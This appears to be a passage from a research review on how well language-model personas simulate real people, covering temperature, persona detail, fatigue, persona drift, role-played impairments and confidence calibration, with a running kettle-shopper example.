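Each kind of writer contributes to the prediction according to how well it fits the conversation. Mentioning a night shift gives more weight to people who work nights, but that still includes many kinds of people. Assistant training moves most of the weight to a single kind of writer, who is helpful, polite and clear, so a tuned model playing Dana writes a nurse who sounds like an assistant.

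Kang tested seven base models and their tuned versions on five collections of conversations. One test measured the probability each model assigned to messages written by real people. On Reddit replies, the base version of Qwen3-14B gave each token, on a geometric average, about 6.5 times the probability that the tuned version did. For Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model the factor was about 1.25, so the loss from tuning differs a good deal between models.

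Another test used travel-planning dialogues in which the user holds a private list of wishes, such as outdoor seating. When the assistant opened by asking how the user was, the human and the base model replied that they were fine, while the tuned model said the same and immediately asked for places with outdoor seating. Tuned models stated 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per message, against 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. The tau-bench study also found that simulated customers give details too early, but the base models here largely did not.

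The results are weaker for the order of users' actions, such as making requests and supplying facts. The tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B followed the human order about as well as the base version. Kang gave the tuned models only a brief instruction to simulate the user, and a fuller prompt might have narrowed some of the gaps. In each test, the models wrote the next message in an existing conversation, so no simulated user had to stay in character through a long session.

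Base models are awkward to use because they continue text and do not reliably follow instructions, they have fewer safeguards, and companies do not release the base versions of their strongest models. As a compromise, Kang had a base model write several candidate messages and a tuned model choose one without rewriting it. These pairs kept nearly all of the base model's variety and matched the human order of requests and replies better than any single model.

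### What the temperature setting can change

A researcher who has only a tuned model can still raise the temperature. The model gives each candidate next word $i$ a score $z_i$, and the program turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i / T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j / T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Dividing by a larger $T$ brings the scores closer together, which makes the probabilities more even. Doubling $T$ from 1 to 2 has the same effect as taking the square root of every probability and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

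In an invented example, Dana chooses among three kettles, and the model's preference for the first one is mild, strong or almost absolute:

| Preference | Probabilities at $T = 1$ | Probabilities at $T = 2$ | Chance of the second or third kettle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50%, 30%, 20% | 42%, 32%, 26% | from 50% to 58% |
| Strong | 98%, 1%, 1% | 83%, 8%, 8% | from 2% to 17% |
| Almost absolute | 99.98%, 0.01%, 0.01% | 98%, 1%, 1% | from 0.02% to 2% |

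The model's confidence, often given as the reason a higher temperature fails to restore the spread, explains the failure only when the model is nearly certain. Confidence of 98% is not enough, because doubling the temperature then adds far more variety than it does to a mild preference, which already produced varied answers.

Temperature also never changes how the model ranks the options. If most real nurses would buy the second kettle but the model gives the first a higher probability, raising the temperature can bring the two closer to a tie but cannot put the second ahead.

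Some tuned models are that certain. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) asked 108 people to rate someone's ability from 1 to 5 after reading a sentence with "even" or "only". "Even Mike can bake a cake" suggests that Mike is a poor baker, while "Only Mike can bake a cake" suggests that he is a good one. People rated the "only" sentences 4.31 on average, whereas Llama 3.3 70B, which rated each sentence 20 times in each of four layouts at a temperature of 1, gave them a 5 every time. When Brousse and Radpour repeated some items at temperatures from 0 to 2, the ratings hardly changed. If the model had given its most likely answer a probability of 98% at a temperature of 1, about three runs in 20 would have differed at a temperature of 2, so the actual probability must have been much closer to 100%.

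Ziaei found a similar rigidity in a version of Tulu fine-tuned on survey answers. Raising its temperature from 0 to 1 changed 3.7% of the answers and increased the ratio of SDs from 0.50 to 0.51.

Other models do loosen up, but their extra answers are often ones that people would not give. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, used the oldest of word games, in which a person hears a cue such as "beach" and replies with the first word that comes to mind. They compared the replies of 100 people to each of 490 cues with 100 replies from each of three tuned models. Typicality in the table is the average popularity of a reply among people, measured in SDs above the mean popularity of all the replies that people gave to that cue:

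| | Distinct replies per cue, $T = 1$ | Distinct replies per cue, $T = 2$ | Typicality, $T = 1$ | Typicality, $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 14.5 | 33.8 | 1.50 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 27.5 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.56 | 2.47 |

People gave an average of 38.4 distinct replies per cue, with a typicality of 1.67. For "beach", they gave 30 different words, and 47% of people said "sand". Qwen said "sand" all 100 times at a temperature of 1, and raising the temperature to 2 barely widened its replies overall. Rodriguez and colleagues compare Qwen to a single prototypical person.

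Mistral at a temperature of 2 came close to people in the number of replies per cue, but its typicality fell to 0.63. Across all cues it used 9,749 different words, compared with 9,175 for people, but much of this variety came from words that people rarely or never gave.

The most favourable evidence for raising the temperature comes from *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025), which covers nine experiments on managers' decisions, such as how much stock to order or what minimum price to set in an auction. Language models reproduced most of the effects, but their answers clustered on a few values. Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature of Qwen-32B from 0.5 to 4, along with other settings that control which words the model can pick. Higher temperatures widened the distribution of answers. The best settings cut the distance between the simulated and human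 distributions by 12% to 76%, depending on the experiment.

Above a temperature of 1.5, the model often stopped giving usable numbers. Zhang and colleagues allowed three attempts at each answer and left the simulations that still failed out of their comparison. The best temperature also differed between experiments. A setting of 3 was enough to match a larger model in a study of pricing contracts, but in one of the auction studies the model needed 3.5 or 4. The team found these settings by comparing the output with human data, which researchers who rely on simulated people usually don't have.

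### Why repeated runs are not different people

A researcher might run the Dana persona a thousand times and treat the results as if they came from a thousand nurses. Brousse and Radpour object that the differences between runs are noise around one fixed judgement, while people differ because they see the matter in different ways.

For a single question, whether the objection holds depends on the model. If the model's probability of giving each answer matched the share of real people fitting the description who would give it, a thousand runs would be as good as a random sample of a thousand such people. Kang's argument implies that base models come closest to matching those shares. When the probabilities are wrong, more runs only give a more precise estimate of the wrong probabilities.

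Randomness from temperature fails once there is a second question, even if the model is perfect on each question separately. A real nurse who pays extra for a quiet kettle will probably still mind noise next month, and may also want a quiet dishwasher. Ahn and colleagues used Toubia's data set, in which participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, and estimated that 61.2% of the variance in people's departures from the average answer was stable. A departure produced by temperature lasts for only one run, so Dana may love silence in one run and not care about it in the next. Putting her earlier answers into the prompt can keep her consistent, but that consistency comes from the text rather than the temperature.

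Random draws also model one person's changes over time poorly, because they don't depend on what has happened to that person. In the stock-ordering experiments, human managers reacted to recent events, such as running out of stock, even when reacting did them no good. When Zhang and colleagues told a model to reason before each decision, it often settled on one quantity and justified repeating it. The more a simulated manager's reasoning showed this "freezing", the more the spread of its orders tended to differ from the human spread.

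### Do fuller descriptions help?

If repeated runs of one description do not produce different people, a researcher can write different descriptions. Since detailed facts about real individuals are expensive to collect, many researchers have a language model invent the details.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, show how adding detail to personas can go wrong. They began with age, sex, race and state from American census data and had models add first facts such as income and occupation, then tastes and political views, and finally a free-form life story. Given a 32-year-old Hispanic woman in Texas, one model produced Elena Moreno, who grew up speaking Spanish at home, is close to her heritage and has a degree in business administration. The team generated about a million personas with six models and used them to simulate elections and opinion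 surveys.

The results moved further from reality as the models wrote more of each persona. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the personas and cast the votes, the bare census descriptions came closest to the real 2024 presidential election, while the life stories gave every state to the Democrats. The same happened for 2016 and 2020, although those results were probably in the training data. The personas also leaned towards greener cars and more progressive choices, though Li and colleagues had no human answers to those questions. Each added detail reflects what the writing model treats as plausible for a person, and the answering model then uses it as a fact about the voter.

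Life stories can help when a base model writes them. In Kang's Anthology method, a base model answers an open request such as "Tell me about yourself" many times. A matching program then picks the stories whose likely narrators best fit the demographics of real survey respondents, and each story is placed before the survey questions. On Pew surveys, this brought the simulated answers closer to people's than shorter descriptions did, by up to 18% for under-represented groups. The two studies differ in too many ways for us to conclude that their results differ because of which model wrote the stories, but a base model is less likely to turn everyone into the same agreeable person.

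Real facts about real people are the best case for fuller descriptions, and Ahn and colleagues measured how much those facts contribute. They split person $p$'s answer to question $i$ into four parts:

$$y_{pi} = \mu_i + a_p + b_{pi} + \varepsilon_{pi}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average answer to the question, $a_p$ is the person's general tendency to answer high or low, $b_{pi}$ is the person's lasting view on that question, such as liking jazz more than most people do, and $\varepsilon_{pi}$ is noise. In Toubia's data, the general tendency accounted for 6.4% of the variance around the average answer, views on particular questions for 54.8%, and noise for 38.8%.

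A twin can look accurate by predicting $\mu_i$ alone, as the 19-study test showed. Ahn and colleagues therefore measured how much of the variance in people's departures from the average the twins in that test could explain. The twins explained 0.10% with no personal information, 2.19% with demographic facts and 4.44% with each person's full record. The explained variance fell to almost nothing when the twins were shuffled among the participants, so the information does reach the right twin. But if departures are as stable in that test as in Toubia's data, a perfect predictor could explain about 61%.

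The model is partly at fault. Ridge regression, a simple statistical method, explained 9.00% from the same records, although it could also learn from other participants' answers to the question. The records are probably partly at fault too, because they describe a person in general and may contain nothing about coriander. The twins captured far more of people's particular views on government policies than on other subjects. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of their particular views, compared with about 10% for the twins. Wider spread would not fix this, since a model trained on human answers nearly matched the human spread but captured individuals' particular views less well than it did before that training.

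### Traits that change with the experiment

The model fills gaps in a persona's description using whatever else is in the prompt. Simulations usually assume persona completeness, meaning that the profile holds everything about the person that affects the response. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that when this assumption fails, an experiment can change who the simulated person is.

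Suppose a researcher simulates the same 30-year-old man talking to each of two health-coaching chatbots to find out which one people prefer. One chatbot uses technical language about training and the other speaks in general terms. To keep each conversation coherent, the model may write the man as a serious athlete in the first and as someone who rarely exercises in the second. If the second man is happier, his chatbot may be better, or he may just be easier to please.

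Let $L$ be the traits that the description states, $X$ all of the person's traits, $A$ the version of the chatbot and $Y$ the person's rating. The simulated average for version $a$ is

$$E[Y \mid A = a, L] = \int E[Y \mid A = a, X, L]\; P(X \mid A = a, L)\, dX.$$

In a real experiment with random assignment, the last factor would be $P(X \mid L)$, the same in both groups, because meeting a chatbot doesn't change how fit someone was beforehand. In the simulation, this factor depends on $a$, so the comparison mixes the effect of the chatbot with a difference between two populations.

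Lin and colleagues detected the shift by asking simulated people about things that the experiment could not have changed, such as their race, their citizenship or whether they had already heard of a book. In one set-up the simulated people read a leading statement before a political question, and in others a chatbot praised or criticised a book or a film. Their answers often differed between the two versions of an experiment. In the film set-up, the two smallest and oldest models shifted least. Lin and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that a model that is better at inferring context is also better able to invent a person who fits it.

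Their remedy is to ask the simulated person for a missing trait after each version of the experiment, choose one of the answers at random, and add it to the description for both versions in the next round. Adding generic facts did not reliably reduce the shift. In the political experiment, region, income, education and marital status made it worse for several models, including a Gemma and a Qwen model. Adding religion often reduced it, and so did answers to questions chosen for the experiment's topic. The estimated treatment effect changed over the first few rounds and then settled. In the chatbot experiments, the shift hardly fell for GPT-OSS-20B.

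Lin and colleagues warn that each trait they hold fixed may narrow the simulated population, so they try to fix only as many as they need to keep the two groups alike.

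## Does a simulated person get tired?

Dana's energy falls as she shops for a kettle, while her age and income stay the same. She may compare the first three kettles carefully and, forty minutes later, take whichever one is on the screen. To reproduce this, a simulation needs a state that builds up while she works, shifts her choices in a particular direction, and wears off when she rests.

### What tiredness does to people

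The best evidence on fatigue comes from studies of sleep loss. In the usual test, a person watches a screen for ten minutes and presses a button whenever a counter appears. People who are short of sleep respond more slowly on average and have more lapses (responses that take longer than half a second). In 2003, Hans Van Dongen, David Dinges and colleagues reported on volunteers who spent four, six or eight hours a night in bed for two weeks. Those with six hours or less got worse day after day, until some performed as badly as people who had stayed awake for two nights. Yet their ratings of their sleepiness rose little after the first few days. A simulation of a tired person therefore has to model reported sleepiness and performance separately.

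Long stretches of dull work have a similar effect, called the vigilance decrement. *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026) defines it as critical errors becoming more likely as time on task increases. It happens to most people, especially in repetitive tasks.

*Keeping Users Engaged During Repeated Administration of the Same Questionnaire* (2023) cites evidence that fatigue in long or repeated surveys lowers completion rates and answer quality. In a 2009 experiment by Mirta Galesic and Michael Bosnjak, people were less likely to start or finish a web survey when its announced length was greater, and their answers to later questions were faster, shorter and more alike. *SurveyMan* (2014), a program for finding faults in surveys, distinguishes people quitting at the same position, whichever question appears there, from people quitting at the same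 question. The first pattern suggests fatigue or low pay, and the second suggests a bad question.

Judges may well tire, but we can't tell by how much from a famous study of their decisions. In 2011, Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that Israeli judges granted about 65% of parole requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, with the rate returning to about 65% after a meal break. Critics replied that the order of cases was not random, because prisoners without a lawyer, who rarely win parole, tended to come last. Andreas Glöckner showed in 2016 that judges could produce much of this pattern by not starting long cases just before a break, since favourable rulings take longer.

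The other finding is ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply. In Roy Baumeister's 1998 experiment, people who had to eat radishes while resisting chocolate gave up sooner on an unsolvable puzzle. In 2016, a replication by 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero, and a later one by 36 laboratories found 0.06. These experiments used tasks lasting minutes, so they do not cast doubt on the effects of lost sleep or long hours.

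The disputed findings are poor tests of a simulation. A language model's training data contains many more retellings of the parole study than criticisms of it. If a simulated judge became harsher before lunch, the model might be reproducing a well-known story, so matching the published result would not show that the simulation was right about judges.

### Why response times matter

The drift-diffusion model describes a quick choice between two options, such as whether a product matches its description. Evidence builds up unevenly over time until it reaches one of two boundaries, and the person then gives the answer that belongs to that boundary:

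$$dX_t = v\,dt + s\,dW_t.$$

Here $X_t$ is the evidence at time $t$, and $dW_t$ is random noise of size $s$. In *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026), the drift rate $v$ is the average speed at which evidence builds up. The boundaries lie at 0 and $a$, so the boundary separation $a$ measures how much evidence the person wants before answering. The full response time also includes the time needed to see the question and press a key.

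Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, start from the standard formulas for accuracy and decision time. If the evidence begins halfway between the boundaries, these are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-va/s^2}}, \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{2v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{va}{2s^2}\right).$$

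With noise of 1, they give the following results for four invented people:

| | Drift rate | Boundary separation | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Tired | 0.5 | 2 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Tired but more careful | 0.5 | 4 | 88% | 3.05 |
| Fresh but in a hurry | 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 |

Halving the drift rate makes a person both slower and less accurate. She can recover the lost accuracy by requiring twice as much evidence, but each decision then takes four times as long as it did when she was fresh. A fresh person who hurries by requiring half as much evidence makes as many mistakes as a tired person who keeps her usual threshold, so only their response times distinguish them. Tiredness can also make people hurry. The faster answers late in Galesic and Bosnjak's survey look more like the result of requiring less evidence than of accumulating it more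 slowly.

A model's response time is not comparable to a person's because it depends on the length of the text and the speed of the computers running the model. *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) recommends that survey researchers treat unusually fast completion of demanding sections as a possible sign that a respondent is a machine.

The nearest substitute for response time is the number of tokens a reasoning model generates before it answers. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), models such as GPT-OSS-120B generated more of these tokens on questions that took people longer, even after controlling for question length. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used made-up words, reports a positive link for OpenAI's o4-mini but no general correspondence. Both studies compare hard questions with easy ones, so they don't test for fatigue,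 which makes a person slower on the same question than she was an hour earlier.

Models can also estimate human timing. In *Path to Intelligence* (2025), a model's typical error in predicting response times fell from 27.23 time steps with one example to 6.38 with six. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) tested five illusions of time, such as an empty evening seeming longer than a busy one. The model predicted every illusion that human readers showed, but exaggerated them. The paper's explanation is that a model predicts what would feel longer to a person and has no clock that runs fast or slow.

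A time limit restricts how much people can write, but it doesn't restrict simulated participants in the same way. In a task from *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025), people had one minute to name words beginning with a given letter, and they produced 16.89 correct words on average. The simulated participants could write any number of words, so the researchers put the human participant's number of correct words in the prompt. Even so, 12 of the 45 model set-ups wrote significantly too many. GPT-4 Turbo's word count differed from the human count by an average of 57 words.

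### Nowhere for tiredness to build up

Because a language model works only from the text so far, the probabilities of its next answer are the same whether the session pauses for a second or a week. A persona can therefore stay tired from one step to the next only if something in the text indicates that it is tired.

Many simulations start a new session for every question, so the simulated person cannot tire as the questions accumulate. There is often a good reason for this. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) started each of the 4,962 runs in their first experiment with an empty session so that the runs would be statistically independent.

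The simulated Dana also gives up nothing by reading another review, whereas the real Dana gives up time she could spend asleep, so at some point the next review is not worth reading to her. When the simulated Dana's session ends early, it is because an errand failed, she reached a limit on the number of actions, or the session reached a random stopping point like the one in the photograph experiment.

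However, the text grows during a continuous session, and a good enough model might predict from it that a persona who has worked a night shift and completed eighty questions would give a short, careless answer next. People have written plenty about skimming the end of a long form. The design of language models does not rule out this kind of prediction, but assistant training works against it by rewarding complete and careful answers.

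Older kinds of simulation model tiredness explicitly. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), simulated experts share a classification job with an AI system. An expert's accuracy $w(\rho)$ depends on the work done so far, $\rho$. It improves during a warm-up, reaches a peak and then falls along an S-shaped curve. Cases that the AI handles do not add to $\rho$. The experts' fatigue affects their accuracy, though they never describe feeling tired. Balog and Zhai list such precise control as a strength of rule-based simulators, and difficulty in controlling cognitive limits as a weakness of LLM-based ones. A later section examines attempts to give LLM personas a fatigue variable.

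### Does a hard conversation affect the next decision?

Researchers can test mental effort without waiting hours for people to tire. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,100 people talk to a chatbot before making a decision. The chatbot asked some people simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether they liked pop music. It described four musicians to others and told them to remember the details. The musicians were described in terms of one another, so that the fourth gave as many shows as the second and earned as much as the third.

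The decision then tested for status quo bias, the tendency to stick with what is already in place. In one scenario, participants decided how to divide a road-safety budget. After the easy conversation, 51% chose a 60/40 split when it was the current policy, compared with 14% when the current policy was an even split. After the hard conversation, the figures were 47% and 16%. People found the hard conversation more demanding (3.28 against 1.97 on the rating scale) and took longer to respond, but their bias hardly changed.

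Pilli and Nallur then gave GPT models each participant's demographic details and the conversation up to the decision. They measured bias by Cohen's $h$, which compares two percentages on a scale from 0 to about 3.14. In the budget scenario, people scored 0.78 after the easy conversation and 0.79 after the hard one. GPT-4.1, told only that it was taking part in a study, scored 1.50 and 0.89, so the hard conversation made the simulated people much less biased but barely affected the real ones. In a scenario about changing jobs, people scored 0.46 and 0.58. GPT-4.1 scored 2.8 after both conversations, so it almost always kept the current job.

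Pilli and Nallur conclude that the models reproduced human biases "with precision". But they measured precision only by whether a bias in the simulation also appeared among people, across six combinations of scenario and conversation, and did not account for the bias's size. Predictions about individuals were only slightly less accurate when random text replaced the participants' replies, so the models made little use of any signs in those replies that a person was struggling.

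A few minutes of mental arithmetic does not amount to fatigue, and it did not measurably change people's bias in this experiment. The results do show that a demanding conversation can change a simulated decision for reasons unrelated to how people respond to demand.

### Long outputs and crowded prompts

Some researchers use the word "fatigue" for a fault in the model itself. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, define "cognitive fatigue" as a gradual loss of coherence and reliability while a model writes a long text. They combine three measurements, taken at every word, into an index:

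$$FI_t = 0.40\,\phi_A(A_t) + 0.35\,\phi_E(E_t) + 0.25\,\phi_D(D_t).$$

$A_t$ is the attention the model gives to its original instructions, $E_t$ is how evenly it spreads its probabilities over possible next words, and $D_t$ is how far its internal state has moved since the end of the prompt. Each $\phi$ turns a measurement into a score from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. In nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the index rose with the amount of repetition (a rank correlation of 0.94) and predicted task failures well.

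The fault is real, at least in small models, but it has little in common with human tiredness. Marwah and colleagues induced it by adding neutral filler to the prompt. With a 1,446-token prompt, attention to the instructions was close to zero from the first word the model wrote, whereas people tire as they work. The model also tends to repeat itself and become overconfident, while tired people slow down and miss things.

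The remedies also differ from those for human tiredness, which rereading a question does not relieve. In *Chatsparent* (2026), a demonstration by Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues, one remedy is to insert the original prompt again when the model's attention to it drops. On a single test question, this lowered the average index from 0.36 to 0.32. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) uses the term "alienness" for the general problem that a model can match human behaviour on the surface through mechanisms unlike those of people.

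Performance also falls when a prompt contains too much at once. The review *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (Wang et al.) cites a decline of 50% to 60% between the lowest and highest loads. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) compares such failures to those of people with a limited working memory. The comparison is reasonable for overload, but it does not extend to fatigue, which lasts after the demanding work ends. A tired person keeps making mistakes when the work becomes easy, while a model's overload ends when it gets a shorter prompt in a new session.

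### Personas that fade

Persona drift, in which a simulated person gradually departs from its description, is easier to mistake for tiredness because, like tiredness, it increases over a session. The review by Wang and colleagues cites a test in which GPT-4's human-likeness rating fell from 51% after three turns of conversation to 13.3% after twenty.

The most detailed measurements concern simulated students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Leins, Haase and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, simulate such students telling a friend about their school day in conversations of 28 messages. After every four messages, LLM judges that had not seen the persona description rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without any intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

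The simulated students therefore became more attentive as the conversation went on, whereas people's attention declines over a long session. Nobody appears to have tested whether a description of exhaustion loses its effect in the same way. If it does, a simulated Dana would start out exhausted and seem less tired the longer she shopped.

Asking the persona how it is doing would not reveal the problem. In a second experiment, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had simulated students complete a questionnaire about their own symptoms three times during a conversation. For personas with severe symptoms, the self-ratings changed by 0.1 points on a 36-point scale, while outside raters' scores for the symptoms shown in the conversation fell by 4.0 points. Van Dongen's volunteers showed nearly the reverse, since their performance kept worsening while their own ratings levelled off.

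Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues take seriously the possibility that drift comes from a change of topic. As friends chat, the subject may move away from lessons and homework, which leaves fewer chances to mention distraction. When fixed questions kept returning to those situations, observed symptoms fell by only 0.1 points instead of 4.0. The model may have been able to portray the persona all along, but nothing in the conversation brought it out. That would still be a problem for a company that tests a chatbot on simulated customers, because real customers can show tiredness without being asked about it regularly.

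Reminders reduce drift but don't stop it. Leins and colleagues compared conversations with several kinds of reminder to conversations with none. Repeating the full description slowed the later decline by 35% to 38%, and a general reminder to stay in character slowed it by 22% to 27%. The most effective method, which slowed the decline by 87%, used another model to compare the student's recent behaviour with its starting level and write a specific correction. That works for a trait that should stay constant, but tiredness should change, so returning Dana to her starting level would remove what the simulation was meant to show.

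### Playing a person with an impairment

A direct instruction can make a model perform worse. In *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025) used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a standard measure of how well people adapt when rules change. The participant sorts 64 cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies, and learns after each card whether the choice was right. After ten correct choices in a row, the rule changes without warning. The score is the number of these runs completed.

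Hao and colleagues tested three models from 2024, ten times each. They then told the models to play people with one of three impairments: trouble keeping a goal in mind, trouble suppressing impulses, or trouble adapting to change. Thirty healthy people averaged 4.73 runs. The models scored as follows:

| | No impairment | Goals | Impulses | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
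| GPT-4o | 4.6 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

Of the three meanings of representing a state set out at the start, this result goes beyond the first, voicing the state, but only partly meets the second, carrying it forward. The instruction changed the model's choices on the cards, but each score covers the whole test, so it cannot show a state that builds up from one card to the next. *Two-Faced Social Agents* shows that a persona's description does not always affect how well the model performs. GPT-5 answered questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, as personas from different social backgrounds, and its answers showed no detectable difference between backgrounds. A model seems to apply a limit more readily when the prompt names the deficit than when the description merely implies it.

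The experiment does not show that the simulated impairments match real ones. Hao and colleagues write that the patterns align with those of patients, but they tested no patients. They also state that poor impulse control did the most damage in every model, but in GPT-4o trouble with goals did more. The classic sign of frontal-lobe damage in this test is perseveration, in which a person keeps sorting by the old rule. When Gemini played someone with poor impulse control, these errors fell from 6.8 to 6.4 per test, while all other errors rose from 3.5 to 20.1. Hao and colleagues warn that such role-play may reflect stereotypes of patients.

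The impairment was also present from the first card. A Dana instructed to be exhausted might sort badly in the same way, but she would be equally exhausted at card 1 and card 64, and the work would not have tired her.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have given people and simulated personas the same long task and compared how their accuracy or readiness to quit changed from start to finish. The closest study compares how demanding people and a simulated person find the same tasks.

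Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic TLX*, used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration from 0 to 100. Each of 162 people did three versions of one task, which was writing emails, buying goods in a mock online shop or solving a mystery with a chatbot. A persona running on Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same work and filled in the same questionnaire. The correlation between its average ratings and people's was highest in the chatbot task, at 0.834. Its ratings were closest to people's when the model played a human and carried out the task before rating it.

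The correlation is less impressive than it looks because it pools six kinds of rating. Just knowing that writing an email takes more mental than physical effort would produce some agreement. People found the shop more taxing when it hid product names and moved option descriptions to a separate guide than when the purchase itself was more complicated, but the persona rated the complicated purchase as more taxing. It also underestimated the workload of both text-based tasks.

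Kuo and colleagues present their method as a way to forecast workload before anyone attempts a task, and it may do that well enough to compare two designs. But their study did not test tiredness. They varied the order of the three versions so that the effects of time on task would average out, and they excluded 26 submissions that did not show genuine effort, such as emails finished in under ten minutes. Some of those participants may have been tired of the task.

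A direct test would need a long, dull task with right answers, such as checking 400 product listings for mistakes. The researchers would pay participants for each listing and let them stop at any time. Listings would appear in random order so that later ones were no harder on average. Half the participants, chosen at random, would take a fifteen-minute break halfway through. The researchers would record every answer, its response time and when each person quit.

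Simulated versions of the same people would then do the job with the same option to stop and no instruction to act tired. One group would check each listing in a new session. Another would work in one continuous session, and a third would be given unrelated text of equal length in place of the earlier work. For the break, some personas would read that fifteen minutes had passed, while others would continue in a cleared session.

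Two numbers would summarise each group. The first is the slope $\beta$ in

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{error at listing } k)}{1 - P(\text{error at listing } k)} = \alpha + \beta k,$$

which shows how quickly mistakes accumulate. The second is the quitting rate at each listing,

$$h(k) = \frac{\text{number who stop at listing } k}{\text{number still working at listing } k}.$$

If unrelated text raised the personas' errors as much as real work did, the cause would be the length of the text. Errors that dropped only when the session was cleared would also suggest that cause. A persona that carried tiredness forward would make more mistakes after work than after filler, and fewer after reading that it had rested. To match people, its $\beta$ and $h(k)$ would also have to be close to theirs, including the effect of the break. The simulation would have no equivalent of response times, so the experiment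 could not show whether a persona's late mistakes resembled those of a tired person or a hurried one.

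## Can a simulated person be unsure in the way people are?

Dana has found a kettle she likes, but she isn't sure it will fit under her low kitchen shelf. She could measure the space, ask the shop's chatbot how tall the kettle is, leave it in the basket until tomorrow, or buy it and hope it fits. Her choice depends largely on how sure she feels.

Suppose that sending a kettle back would cost her £20 in postage and trouble, while measuring the shelf costs £1 worth of effort. If she thinks the kettle will fit with probability $p$, buying it unmeasured has an expected cost of £20 times $(1 - p)$, so measuring is worthwhile whenever

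$$20(1 - p) > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad p < 0.95.$$

A shopper who is 80% sure a kettle will fit fetches the tape measure, but at 97% sure she doesn't bother. If she feels 97% sure about kettles that fit only 80% of the time, not measuring saves her £1 worth of effort but costs her £4 on average.

In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) divide metacognition, the sense of one's own thinking, into monitoring and control. Monitoring includes judging how likely you are to be right, and control is changing what you do as a result. Students who overestimate what they know tend to prepare too little, and underconfident students may put their effort in the wrong places.

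Doubt also affects how people deal with one another. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, note that teams use expressions of confidence to decide whose judgement to trust, and that people infer hesitation from how long someone takes to answer. A person who is unsure may also give way when contradicted, or tick "don't know" on a questionnaire. A simulated Dana without realistic doubt could therefore be unrealistic in all of these ways, even if her preferences in kettles were accurate.

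### Calibration and sensitivity

Confidence can be inaccurate in two ways. It can be poorly calibrated, meaning that stated confidence doesn't closely match how often the answers are right, or it can have low sensitivity, meaning that it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones well.

Suppose Ann and Ben each answer the same ten questions about kitchen appliances and get seven right. Ann says she is 70% sure of every answer. Ben says he is 95% sure of his seven right answers and 85% sure of his three wrong ones.

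| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 70% | 70% |
| Average confidence | 70% | 92% |
| Calibration error | 0 points | 29 points |
| Sensitivity | 0.5 | 1 |

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|,$$

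where $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $n$ is the total. All of Ann's answers fall into one group, which is 70% right, so her error is zero. Ben's seven answers at 95% were all right, a gap of 5 points, and his three at 85% were all wrong, a gap of 85 points. His error is $0.7 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 85 = 29$ points.

The table measures sensitivity as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Ben is always more confident in his right answers than in his wrong ones, but he is so sure of every answer that he may not check any. Ann knows that about three of her answers are wrong but not which ones to look up.

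People tend to overestimate how well they did on hard tests and underestimate how well they did on easy ones, a pattern the psychologists Don Moore and Paul Healy described in 2008. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) starts from this pattern. A faithful simulated person has to make both mistakes.

### The model's doubt and the persona's doubt

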